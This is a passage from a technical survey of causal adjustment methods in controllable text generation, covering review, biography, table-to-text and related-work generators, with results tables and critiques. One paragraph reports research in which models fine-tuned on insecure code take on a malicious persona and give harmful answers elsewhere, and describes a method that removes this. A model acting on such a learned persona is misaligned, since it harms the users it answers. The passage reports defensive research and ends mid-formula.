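Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this treatment leakage, meaning that the text still depends on the treatment among cases with the same confounder. They simulated data with a true effect of 5 and used GPT-2 to write documents in which some paragraphs reflected a hidden confounder and others the treatment. Ignoring the confounder gave an estimate of −2.3. Adjusting for the full documents gave −7.0, because the text predicted the treatment almost perfectly. Removing the treatment paragraphs before adjusting gave 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.8), but removing the confounder paragraphs as well gave −2.9. This is a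 single simulation in which the researchers knew what each paragraph reflected, but it shows that adjusting for text with treatment leakage can give a worse estimate than not adjusting at all.

Controllable generation is a harder case because the code comes from the text that is also the outcome. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) recommends using only text from before the treatment, but this task has none.

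Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, analyse an example very close to the Yelp one. The treatment is the sentiment of a product review, the confounder is the product's category, and the outcome is whether a reader buys. They prove a bound on overlap. If the best classifier recovers the treatment from a code with error rate R, at most a share R/α of documents can have a treatment probability between α and 1 − α. For the Yelp proportions, a code that contained only the category would leave an error rate of 10%, and every review would have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 of being positive. If the error rate were 2%, at most a fifth of the reviews could have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

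Neubrander and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of erasing everything in the code that predicts sentiment. A confounder predicts the treatment by definition, so this would erase the category too. Instead, they mask the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated", before a model learns the representation. In their simulations, masking improved overlap and reduced bias.

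Hu and Li leave the words in place and add three losses during training. For each training review, they infer z, flip the sentiment to x′, and decode a counterfactual review y′.

- The attribute loss is low if a sentiment classifier judges that y′ has the new sentiment. A decoder that ignores x does badly on it.
- The confounder loss infers a new code z′ from y′ and penalises its distance from z. If the code contained the sentiment, a successful flip would change the code, so this loss pushes sentiment out of it.
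- The label loss applies where a category label exists, and rewards a z′ from which the category can still be predicted. It penalises a flip that turns a complaint about a haircut into praise for a soup.

The pair describe the purpose of the last two as "balance", meaning that positive and negative examples should have matching codes. Taken literally, that would remove the confounder itself, since restaurants are more common among the positive reviews. But the confounder loss compares each review only with its own counterfactual, so a code that records the category and nothing about sentiment satisfies it perfectly.

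### Results on reviews and biographies

The Yelp training set has 510,000 reviews, each cut to at most 20 tokens. Only 10,000 of them, less than 2%, have a category label, and sentiment and category disagree in 1,000 of those. The second dataset, Bios, has 43,000 training biographies and a 95% correlation between gender and occupation group. Most of the women are in a group that includes nurses, dietitians and paralegals, and most of the men are in one that includes rappers, DJs and surgeons. Of the 3,000 biographies with an occupation label, 150 have the unusual pairing.

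The simplest baseline is a language model conditioned on the attribute alone. The second also takes the category or occupation as input, and a classifier predicts the missing labels. The third, GeDi, adjusts the first baseline's word probabilities using another language model conditioned on the confounder.

Each system generated 10,000 texts for automatic scoring. Control accuracy is the share of texts in which a classifier detects the requested attribute. Bias is the share in which another classifier detects the category that usually goes with that attribute, so 50% means no correlation. Hu and Li trained both classifiers on unbiased data. A separate GPT-2 model scores the fluency of the texts by their perplexity.

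| System | Yelp control | Yelp bias | Yelp perplexity | Bios control | Bios bias | Bios perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute only | 79.1 | 78.7 | 50.4 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 17.0 |
| Attribute and predicted label | 80.3 | 78.9 | 50.8 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 18.5 |
| GeDi | 80.9 | 74.3 | 83.2 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 27.8 |
| Causal model, attribute loss only | 91.1 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
| Full causal model | 96.3 | 59.8 | 51.3 | 99.2 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

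The full model has the best control and the lowest bias on both datasets. Classifier errors affect the bias scores. The Yelp category classifier is right 85% of the time on real reviews. If its errors are unrelated to sentiment, text with the training data's 90% agreement would score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. The same calculation for Bios, with a 90% accurate classifier, gives 86%. The attribute-only model's scores of 78.7 and 84.7 are close to these figures, so it seems to have copied the planted correlations almost in full. The causal model's scores correspond to a true agreement of about 64% on Yelp and 66% on Bios. Roughly a third of the excess over 50% therefore remains, whereas exact backdoor adjustment would have removed all of it.

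The second baseline needs no latent variable. If the category were drawn independently of the sentiment and the decoder followed that category, this model would perform a plain backdoor adjustment and score close to 50 on bias. It scored 78.9 on Yelp, so at least one of those conditions failed.

On Bios, the improvement came with a loss of fluency. Perplexity rose from 17.0 to 32.0, compared with 18.0 for real biographies. Unusual pairings of gender and occupation can explain only a little of this increase. Even if the scoring model had learned the 95% correlation, removing it completely would add only about 1.3 nats to a 20-token text, raising perplexity from 17.0 to about 18.2. The rest of the increase must come from less natural wording.

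Human raters saw a smaller loss of fluency. Three people annotated 100 sentences from the full causal model and 100 from the baseline with predicted labels. On Yelp, the causal model scored 97% for control against the baseline's 80%, 56% for bias against 73%, and 3.85 for fluency against 3.90 on a five-point scale. On Bios, it scored 99% for control against 96%, 60% for bias against 82%, and 4.25 for fluency against 4.43. With 100 sentences, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the Yelp bias of 56% is compatible with either no remaining correlation or a substantial one.

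### Why sampling from the marginal was not enough

The fourth row of the table is an ablation without the confounder and label losses. This version still has a latent z and draws it independently of the attribute, as the backdoor formula requires, but its bias on Yelp is 89.2, more than ten points worse than that of the model with no causal components. The formula's guarantee applies only if z is a valid adjustment set, and drawing z from its marginal distribution does not make it one.

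The attribute loss probably caused the bias to rise above the baseline. Its classifier was trained on the biased reviews to predict sentiment, and its accuracy on a balanced test set was only 83%. If it was right on nearly all the usual pairings of sentiment and category in that set, it must have been wrong on about a third of the unusual ones. Such a classifier treats talk of food as evidence of a positive review. When the decoder rewrites a complaint about a haircut as a positive review, making the text positive can lower the loss, and adding a mention of food can lower it further. Hu and Li give the possibility of bias in this classifier as a reason for the other two losses. The score of 89.2 exceeds even the 85% that the category classifier would give for perfect agreement in ordinary reviews, so the ablated model's texts were probably more stereotyped than its training data.

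On Bios, bias falls from 84.7 to 70.1 even without the balancing losses. Adding those losses lowers it by only another 7.7 points, compared with 29.4 on Yelp. The paper's statement that the ablated version fails to reduce bias effectively therefore fits Yelp much better than Bios. A plausible explanation is that biographies mark gender with pronouns, so a classifier can rely less on occupation. The gender classifier used in training reached 91% on balanced data.

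The ablation removes both balancing losses at once and leaves the sampling step unchanged, so it cannot separate the effects of the two losses or show how much the sampling step contributes. To measure the sampling step's contribution, one could take a single trained model and compare its scores when codes are drawn from p(z) with its scores when they are drawn from p(z | x). If the scores hardly differed, the gains would be due to the losses rather than the backdoor formula.

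Some of the improvement in control certainly has causes other than reduced confounding by category. The pair also tested text editing on a standard set of Yelp reviews that contains only restaurants, so category cannot be a confounder. Adding the balancing losses still raised control accuracy there from 87.1 to 91.9. On the biased reviews, the losses raised it from 75.0 to 77.0 and lowered bias from 67.8 to 61.4. Two older editing systems often returned the biased reviews unchanged, so they scored high for preserving content but had control accuracies of only 44.1 and 35.3.

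### What a planted confounder can show

Planting the correlation gives the experiment a known right answer, which observational data rarely offer. It also makes the task easier than it would be under a real shift. Selecting reviews by sentiment and category changes how often each combination occurs, but not how people write within a combination. If z is the category, p(y | x, z) is therefore the same in the biased and balanced collections, as the backdoor formula requires. Landeiro and Culotta's selection of Twitter users broke this condition because the text was the input there, not the output, and real shifts may break it too.

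The confounder is also binary, and the researchers knew what it was. They motivate the latent z with things nobody can measure, but the labels they supply are the planted variable, and the bias score measures only that variable. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use a few labels to remove a correlation the researchers had already identified. It does not test whether z captures a restaurant's popularity or a customer's tastes, and whether a model of this kind could recover such a variable is a separate theoretical question.

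In Bios, the graph is doubtful because it needs an arrow from occupation to gender, and a person's occupation does not cause their gender. To the extent that gender influences which occupation people enter, occupation is a mediator, and adjusting for it violates the backdoor criterion. Fairness is still a good reason to want a generator that does not make every woman a nurse, but the adjusted distribution is then a choice about how the output should look, not an estimate of what gender causes.

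### Are scores on generated samples a test under shift?

The log-loss table in the worked example measures how well a forecast predicts reviews from a new collection. Hu and Li built balanced collections of 13,000 reviews and 2,000 biographies, but their main results come from scoring the model's own samples. The input has two values, both common in training, so nothing about the input shifts. The scores show that the planted correlation is weaker in the output, which is necessary for predicting balanced data well. But a generator that could produce only four sentences, one for each combination of sentiment and category, could reach a control accuracy of 100 and a bias of 50 and still predict real reviews very badly. Vague text that reveals no category would also bring the bias score towards 50. The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of diversity, fell slightly on Yelp, from 41.4 to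 39.1, and more on Bios, from 46.5 to 40.6. The log-likelihood of the balanced texts would have tested prediction more directly.

Distribution shift also affects the classifiers that score the samples. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, study systems that filter a language model's output with an attribute classifier. If toxic posts in a forum contain more grammatical errors than civil ones, a classifier trained on the forum may use grammar as evidence, and then pass toxic text from a language model because its grammar is flawless. The distribution of the text has changed, but the true relation between text and toxicity has not. Something similar may inflate the scores here. The Yelp sentiment classifier used for evaluation is 87% accurate on real reviews but finds the requested sentiment in 96.3% of the causal model's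 samples, so these samples must be easier to classify than real reviews. The human ratings make it unlikely that the gain in control is an artefact, but they don't establish its size.

*FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) offers a more demanding test, using a correlation that nobody planted. Its generator writes a headline for a news article, with a control code for "short" or "long". A classifier given only the article could predict whether the headline was short or long with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common length. That is a much weaker link than 90%, yet the generator produced the requested length in 89.6% of cases when the code matched the original headline and in only 64.1% when it did not. The second figure measures performance on real articles paired with codes in combinations that are rare in training. The paper's remedies, reweighting the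 data and adding generated counterfactuals, change the training set, not the model.

### Treatment effects of single words

Another approach to controlled generation estimates causal effects for individual words. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, start from a side effect of removing toxicity from language models. Words such as "gay" and "female" often occur in toxic sentences, so a toxicity classifier may penalise them, and a generator trained against that classifier learns to avoid mentioning these groups. They replace the classifier's score for a word w with an average treatment effect (ATE),

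ATE(w) = E_s [ f(s) − E_w′ f(s′) ],

where s ranges over sentences containing w, f is the classifier's toxicity estimate, and s′ is the sentence with w replaced by a likely alternative w′ from a masked language model. An earlier paper by the same two researchers and others gives an example, with "Gender1" standing for a group. The sentence "Gender1 people are stupid" has a toxicity of 0.92. Replacing the group lowers it to 0.88 on average, and replacing "stupid" lowers it to 0.05. The group's effect is thus 0.04 and that of "stupid" is 0.87.

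Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that this effect is at most 0.25 for a spurious word w. The proof assumes that replacement words score no higher than the rest of the sentence, and that every toxic sentence with w contains another word that scores higher than w. It sets the score of w to p, the share of sentences with w that are toxic, and the score of a sentence to that of its highest-scoring word. Replacing w does not change the score of a toxic sentence, because another word sets the maximum. In the other sentences, which make up a share of 1 − p, replacing w lowers the score by at most p. The average effect is therefore at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25.

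The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, that w is never the worst word in a toxic sentence. The experiments score words rather than generate text, and their classifiers differ from the proof's scoring rule, although the measured effects for the listed groups stayed below 0.25. For "gay", a naive Bayes classifier's score of 0.657 became an effect of 0.107. For "African", a neural network's score rose from 0.000 to 0.160.

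The calculation intervenes on the classifier's input and measures the effect on the classifier's output. It is not backdoor adjustment, because it includes no confounder and no sum over z. The measured effect equals the effect on real toxicity only if the classifier is right. If the classifier has learned that the word "gay" is itself toxic, replacing the word lowers the score, and the measured effect includes that error.

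Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023) did use the scores to train generators in the earlier paper, *CFL*. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, with a penalty that combines the effects of all the words in a text. The probability that at least one of OPT's 25 completions was toxic fell from 0.237 to 0.120 for non-toxic prompts, but stayed at 0.966 for toxic ones. The reduction held when the fine-tuning prompts came from a different dataset than the word effects, but the researchers expect the method to fail on words that have no score.

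### Planted correlations in newer models

Later researchers have planted correlations in the training data of larger models, and some have tested the models on data where the correlation has changed. The planted correlations did not always cause harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on answers that contained an irrelevant cue, such as a date in every correct answer, or that covered only a narrow range, such as sums with results from 1 to 5. The flaw affected either 10% or 90% of the training data, and the tests used a wider range of questions. Accuracy often fell when 90% of the data was flawed, most clearly when nearly all the preferred answers were "no answer", but in some mathematics tasks it stayed level or rose slightly. Adjustment cannot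 help where ordinary training does not pick up the planted correlation.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) went further and reversed the correlation between training and testing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. Adding an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher to the training prompts, but not the test prompts, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Instructions that named an unrelated concept worked much worse. The training set has no overlap, so backdoor adjustment with ambiance as the confounder would have had no data on negative reviews that mention it. However, the model had already learned a good deal about sentiment in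 pretraining, and rating a review is easier than writing one because the output is a single number. The method also requires someone to identify the correlation before writing the instruction.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to do without that knowledge. Their confounder is the way the fine-tuning data was compiled. In a well-known dataset of insecure code, every example combines a task (writing vulnerable code) with the persona of a malicious programmer, and models fine-tuned on it also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model as usual and finds the dominant direction of change in each adapted weight matrix. It then fine-tunes the original model again, removing the part of every update that points in that direction. This preserves what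 the original model had learned about the persona and blocks only new reliance on it. The warning in *The Confounder Trap* against erasing everything that predicts the treatment follows the same principle.

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. Training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP more than halved that shift. All three tests use questions unlike the training data, and none needs a label for the confounder. The method instead relies on the assumption that the spurious factor changes the weights more strongly and more uniformly than the task does. That assumption might well fail when sentiment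 is what the model is meant to learn and has a 90% correlation with category.

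## Describing tables with an inferred confounder

Hu and Li had labels for the confounder in a small part of their data. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *De-Confounded Variational Encoder-Decoder for Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, tried to infer the confounder without any labels. Their generator, DCVED, writes a sentence that has to follow from a table by comparing, counting or ranking its entries, not just by copying a cell. One of their tables lists the release dates of the album *Black Ice* by country. The United Kingdom appears twice and the United States once, but a generator built on GPT-2 wrote that the album came out twice in the United States.

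They blame a spurious correlation. The two names are similar, so a model can reach a low training loss by writing a frequent name where a country belongs, without checking which country the table supports. They attribute the correlation to a hidden confounder that influences both the table and the sentence.

### The graph and the training objective

Let x be the table and y the sentence. The graph contains a latent confounder z_c, with arrows to x and y, and a latent mediator z_m on the path x → z_m → y. The mediator represents the choice of what to write about, such as the United Kingdom. Backdoor adjustment averages over z_c and leaves the mediator's dependence on the table intact. As in other variational autoencoders, training maximises a lower bound:

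log p(y | do(x)) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z_m, z_c)] − KL(q(z_c | y) ‖ p(z_c)).

The network computes z_m by projecting and averaging the encoder's representation of the table, so z_m is a fixed function of x. A small transformer computes q(z_c | y) from the sentence alone. Under the assumed graph, the table also contains information about z_c, so this estimate is cruder than one based on both the table and the sentence. The bound holds for any q, but a poor q makes it looser.

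An ordinary conditional variational autoencoder also often draws its code from a distribution that ignores the input. Chen, Tian and colleagues argue that this is wrong if the code stands for a mediator, because a mediator depends on the table. It is right for a confounder, because do(x) removes the arrow from the confounder z_c to the table x.

The bound does not make the codes resemble a real mediator or confounder, so the method adds a proxy for each, made up of names from the table. The mediator's proxy is the list of names that the sentence mentions. The confounder's proxy is the list of unmentioned names that occur at least five times in the training set. One extra network predicts the mediator's proxy from z_m, another predicts the confounder's proxy from z_c, and both log-probabilities are added to the objective.

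To describe a new table, DCVED draws ten values of z_c from p(z_c) and writes a sentence for each. A separately trained selector then picks one. It encodes the table and each sentence with BERT and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. It is trained to score the human-written sentence above the generated ones, and to prefer generated sentences with a better mix of BLEU and an automatic score for truth.

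### Results on two sets of tables

*Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the larger dataset, LogicNLG, which has about 37,000 sentences on 7,392 Wikipedia tables. The smaller one, Logic2Text, has 10,753 sentences on 5,554 tables. Two automatic scores estimate how many generated sentences are true. The parsing score is computed by translating each sentence into a logical query and running it on the table. The entailment score is the share of sentences that a classifier judges the table to support.

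| System built on GPT-2 | LogicNLG BLEU-3 | LogicNLG parsing | LogicNLG entailment | Logic2Text BLEU-3 | Logic2Text parsing | Logic2Text entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 12.6 | 42.1 | 68.7 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 66.5 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 13.5 | 42.6 | 71.8 | 19.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| DCVED, average of ten sentences | 14.2 | 44.3 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 43.7 | 71.9 |
| DCVED with selector | 15.3 | 43.9 | 76.9 | 21.4 | 43.9 | 73.8 |

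On LogicNLG, DCVED raises the entailment score by 5.2 points, but the conditional autoencoder, which has no causal motivation, already raises it by 3.1. The selector adds another 3.0 points, but it was trained using the entailment score. The parsing score, which was not used to train it, fell slightly.

Four raters also judged one sentence per system for each of 200 LogicNLG tables. They found 19.1% of the plain GPT-2 model's sentences true, compared with 25.8% of DCVED's without the selector and 30.8% with it. The standard error of the difference between GPT-2 and DCVED without the selector is up to about 4 points, so only the combined improvement from DCVED and the selector is clear. The raters did not see sentences from the conditional autoencoder, so their judgements cannot show what the causal parts contributed.

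The entailment score is a weak guide to whether a sentence is true. When Chen, Tian and colleagues always picked the candidate that the entailment classifier scored highest, the score rose to 92.2, but the raters found only 37.1% of those sentences true. Chen, Chen and colleagues had warned that both automatic scores rely on imperfect models. In *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later measured the classifier's accuracy at 65.1% on a set of true and false statements about tables.

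### What the ablation isolates

The ablation uses a small transformer without pretraining.

| System | LogicNLG parsing | LogicNLG entailment | Logic2Text parsing | Logic2Text entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent variable | 38.9 | 57.3 | 38.5 | 42.4 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 39.8 | 59.0 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Confounder only | 40.8 | 60.3 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| Confounder with its proxy | 40.1 | 60.2 | 39.4 | 43.5 |
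| Confounder, plus mediator with its proxy | 41.8 | 60.6 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| Full DCVED | 42.6 | 61.2 | 40.9 | 45.2 |

Replacing the conditional autoencoder's code with the latent confounder raises entailment from 59.0 to 60.3 on LogicNLG and from 41.6 to 42.3 on Logic2Text. The 42.3 on Logic2Text is no better than the score of the model without a latent variable. With 4,305 test sentences in LogicNLG and 1,092 in Logic2Text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

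Even if the gain is real, it is hard to attribute to causal adjustment. In the paper's equations, both systems have a decoder p(y | x, z) and a code distribution p(z) that ignores the table. The only difference is that the autoencoder's inference network also receives the table. Both systems therefore compute the same sum over z, although the result is labeled p(y | do(x)) for only one of them.

Adding the mediator and its proxy to the confounder raises entailment by 2.5 points on Logic2Text and by 0.3 on LogicNLG. This part of the system trains the encoder to predict which names a sentence will mention, which is useful for the task but does not adjust for confounding.

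### No test under shift

All these tests use held-out parts of the same two datasets, so none measures performance under distribution shift. On such data, successfully adjusting for a strong confounder should make the output less like the references, as in the worked example with reviews, but DCVED's BLEU scores rose.

The motivating example also does not show that p(y | x) is the wrong target. Every training sentence in LogicNLG is true of its table, so p(y | x) assigns zero probability to a false sentence about the United States. A generator that writes one has failed to learn p(y | x).

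Discouraging the use of common names may still help a small model that fits the data poorly, but a stronger model should need that help less. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4, which received no examples and has no component for causal adjustment. Human raters judged 90% of its LogicNLG sentences faithful to the table, compared with 54% for an older GPT-2 system. Their raters seem to have been more lenient than DCVED's, but the gap between the two models is large.

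LogicNLG also includes an adversarial test, which DCVED's evaluation leaves out. Annotators changed a word or two to make a true sentence false, and the test checks whether a model gives the true version a higher probability. A version that swapped a rare country for a common one would test the United Kingdom example directly. One could create a distribution shift by exchanging country names in the test tables so that names common in training were more often the wrong answer.

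### Inputs and outputs alone are not enough

Suppose nobody had recorded the categories in the review example. Then p(food | do(positive)) is 50% if a hidden category explains why positive reviews mention food more often, and 82% if sentiment does.

If every review were positive, the share mentioning food could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. Positive reviews that mention food make up 41% of the collection. Negative reviews make up another 50%, and we can't tell from the data how many of those would have mentioned food had they been positive.

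*Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) states the general point that the distribution of inputs and outputs does not determine their joint distribution with a hidden confounder. An effect is identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the observed distribution gives the same answer. Here, models that fit equally well give different answers. One response is to keep several of these models. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) does this for images by exploring different causal explanations that fit the data, along with each one's predictions under intervention.

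### How two proxies can identify an effect

Proxies can settle the matter under exact conditions, which Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, worked out. Let U be the hidden confounder, and V and W two proxies for it. (They write Z for the first.) The conditions are:

- Given U, W is independent of both V and the input X.
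- Given U and X, V is independent of the output Y.
- For each input x, the matrix P(W | V, x), which holds the probability of each value of W for each value of V, is invertible. This requires both proxies to have at least as many values as U and to carry information about it.

Then

p(y | do(x)) = P(y | V, x) P(W | V, x)⁻¹ P(W),

where P(y | V, x) is a row of probabilities, one for each value of V, and P(W) is a column. Everything on the right is observable.

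For the reviews, let V be a guess at the category based on the business's name, and W a guess based on its photographs. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to each other, to the sentiment and to the text. The figures for positive reviews are as follows.

| Guess from the name (V) | Guess from the photographs (W) is "restaurant" | Text mentions food |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 78.4% | 87.8% |
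| Other | 61.5% | 65.4% |

Within the positive reviews, both columns depend linearly on the share of restaurants and on nothing else, so food rises by 4/3 of a point for every point in the middle column. In the whole collection, the photographs suggest a restaurant for 50% of reviews. Extending the line down to 50% in the middle column gives 65.4 − 4/3 × 11.5 = 50% for food, the correct answer. The calculation does not use the accuracy of either guess.

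If we treat the category guessed from the name as the true category and adjust for it in the usual way, we get (87.8 + 65.4)/2 = 77%. This removes only a small part of the confounding, because the guess is only a proxy for the confounder.

With a single proxy, Miao and colleagues can in general only test whether the input has any effect at all. But a single proxy is enough if its errors are known. If the name-based guess says "restaurant" for 74% of positive reviews and is right 80% of the time, then 90% of those reviews must be of restaurants. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) extends this reasoning to continuous confounders. The proxy must be a one-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise, and the noise must have a known distribution, which can be normal or one of many others. This distribution can realistically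 be known when, for example, a statistics office adds noise to its data to protect privacy, but nobody knows it for the names in a Wikipedia table.

### The causal-effect autoencoder

DCVED follows a different tradition, which tries to discover the confounder with a neural network. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) proposed the causal-effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). In this model, a code z generates the proxies, the treatment (the input x in our notation) and the outcome, and the treatment also influences the outcome. The inference network receives all three observed quantities, and training favors codes from which the model can reconstruct them. The adjustment formula then averages over z.

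Louizos and colleagues proved that their method recovers the causal effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the confounder, proxies, treatment and outcome. The proof is a short application of backdoor adjustment, and the only difficulty is meeting that condition. They acknowledged that there was little theory to establish when an autoencoder like theirs finds the true model. They accepted this because their method makes weaker assumptions about the form of the confounder, and they relied on the success of these networks elsewhere.

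Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether CEVAE's estimates approach the correct effect as the data grow. They proved that the estimates of a linear version with a one-dimensional code do so at the optimum, if all variables are normally distributed and there are two suitable proxies. Larger neural versions also seemed to converge to the correct effect on such data. But when the true confounder was binary and the code was normally distributed, the estimates settled on a wrong value, while those of an analytical method kept improving.

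When the data contained a copy of each proxy, reconstructing them improved the model's objective so much that its code became a representation of the proxies. The model then adjusted for the proxies directly, which leaves part of the confounding in place. Halving the weight of the proxy loss restored the correct answer, but setting it to zero reduced the estimate to the plain conditional. Rissanen and Marttinen prove that, for the normally distributed data, some of the best solutions at zero weight give this estimate because the code no longer influences both treatment and outcome. On more realistic medical data, no weight gave consistently correct estimates. In practice, nobody would know which weight to choose, because the true effect is unknown.

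### Attempts to repair the theory

Later researchers have mostly added assumptions or measurements. Wu and Fukumizu (2021), in *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models*, argue that recovering the confounder is unnecessary because a summary sufficient to predict the outcome under each treatment is enough. The data determine their autoencoder's code up to a simple rescaling and shift. However, their proof that the autoencoder identifies effects assumes that the observed variables account for all confounding. They also tested it with hidden confounders, but left the theory of that case to future work.

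Burauel, Eberhardt and Besserve (2024), in *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models*, recover effects from input-output pairs alone. Their result is consistent with the review example because they severely restrict the possible models. The hidden confounder must be discrete and choose among clusters of normally distributed noise. The functions that turn this noise into inputs and outputs must be piecewise linear and invertible, and the causal direction must be known. The method recovers the noise behind the output and adjusts for it. Variational autoencoders did not recover the exact effect even in the simplest linear case, so the researchers used a type of network that computes the likelihood exactly. The theorem does not cover sentences, because they are sequences of discrete tokens.

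The problem was still open in 2026, when *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* called identifiability a central challenge for latent-variable models in causal inference. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) recovers a representation of the confounder using an instrument, an observed variable that shifts the treatment independently of the confounder. In simulations by Vollmer and colleagues, CEVAE generally had larger errors than their own method, though theirs had the advantage of being given the noise distribution. The summarisation system in a later section has its own identifiability theorem.

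### Why DCVED's proxies do not meet the conditions

Without proxies, DCVED's objective has the same optimum as ordinary training. The objective is to maximize the average of log Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z) over the training pairs, which is highest when the sum equals p(y | x). Given a flexible enough decoder, a perfectly trained system would therefore produce the plain conditional, whatever the code contained. CEVAE's objective also includes a term for reconstructing the treatment from the code, which can make the sum differ from p(y | x), but DCVED has no such term for its treatment, the table.

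Chen, Tian and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they concede that, without other observed variables, z_c would mainly represent variation independent of the table. Adjusting for a variable independent of x changes nothing, because p(z | x) then equals p(z). So the rise from 59.0 to 60.3 in the ablation must have another cause, such as easier training or chance.

Any causal adjustment must therefore come from the list of unmentioned names. Compared with using the confounder alone, adding this list lowered entailment by 0.1 points on LogicNLG, raised it by 1.2 on Logic2Text, and lowered the parsing score on both. The list also fails the independence conditions of Miao and colleagues. It cannot serve as W, because the names come from the table and so depend on x even when the confounder is fixed. It cannot serve as V either, because for a given table the list depends on which names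 the sentence uses, and therefore on y. The list of mentioned names fails for the same two reasons.

Better proxies might come from outside the table and the sentence, such as the categories of the Wikipedia article. They would still have to meet the third condition, that W varies with V when the table is fixed. If the confounder is something like the table's topic, the table already reveals it, so V adds no information about the confounder and the matrix has no inverse. This is the overlap problem again, and no choice of proxy can solve it.

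## Writing related-work sections with sentence order as the confounder

DCVED had to infer its confounder, and its proxies were inadequate. A later paper, *Causal Intervention for Abstractive Related Work Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), avoids that problem by using sentence order as the confounder, since the position of each sentence can be read directly from the text. Its system generates related-work sections for scientific papers. It takes the abstracts of the papers an author cites and writes a passage of 150 to 180 words that summarises them and relates them to each other. The causal intervention module (CaM) adjusts for sentence order.

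They are concerned with transitional phrases such as "later" and "for example". An author may write "later" because one paper builds on another, or only because second sentences often begin that way. Sentence position is easier for a generator to learn than the relation between papers. A generator that has learned only to follow position will choose unsuitable phrases wherever position no longer matches that relation.

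### The graph and its derivation

Let x be the relations between the cited papers, c the sentence order and y the transitional content. The graph has the arrows c → x, c → y and x → y. Liu and colleagues arrive at the adjustment formula,

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_c p(y | x, c) p(c),

by the general derivation with its last two steps swapped. The result is correct for this graph, where x ← c → y is the only backdoor path and c blocks it.

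The paper's explanation of the graph is less sound. It calls c → x → y the spurious correlation, but that path follows the arrows, so it would be a real effect of order on the phrases. The spurious association between x and y comes from x ← c → y. That path includes the arrow c → y, which the paper keeps because it is reasonable to write "finally" in a last sentence. Cutting c → x still breaks the backdoor path, so the formula holds despite this error.

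### Can sentence order influence the relations between papers?

The arrow c → x is hard to defend, because one cited paper already extends or contradicts another before anyone writes the related-work section. It is much more plausible that this relation influences the sentence order, since authors tend to describe a method before its improvements and to group rival approaches together. In their survey *Related Work and Citation Text Generation*, Li and Ouyang (2024) recall that readers of their own generated sections disliked a purely chronological order when it put papers on different topics into one paragraph.

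If relations shape the order, order is a mediator (x → c → y). Adjusting for it would remove the part of the relations' influence that passes through the order, which is what *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) calls the indirect causal effect.

Liu and colleagues justify the arrow by saying that deep learning models prioritize sentence order because it is easy to learn. That may well be true, but a causal graph has to describe how the texts arose, not what a network does with them. The research field would be a better candidate for a confounder. It influences which papers an author cites, and therefore how those papers relate, as well as how people in the field open their sentences.

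Even if we accept the graph, averaging over positions is a strange goal. Suppose sections have six sentences, and "finally" opens 30% of last sentences and no others, regardless of the relations. The adjusted distribution then gives "finally" a 5% probability of opening each sentence, including the first. But a sentence's position is always available to the generator at test time. As with the review categories, such a variable should be an input, so p(y | x, c) is the better target here.

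### From the formula to the network

CaM sits inside the decoder of a 12-layer transformer that starts from BERT's weights. The decoder represents the i-th word by an embedding e_i, a vector of 768 numbers. The part called primitive intervention is meant to carry out the formula. For each sentence position j from 1 to 6, it computes

e_i^(j) = Linear(e_i ⊕ o_j),

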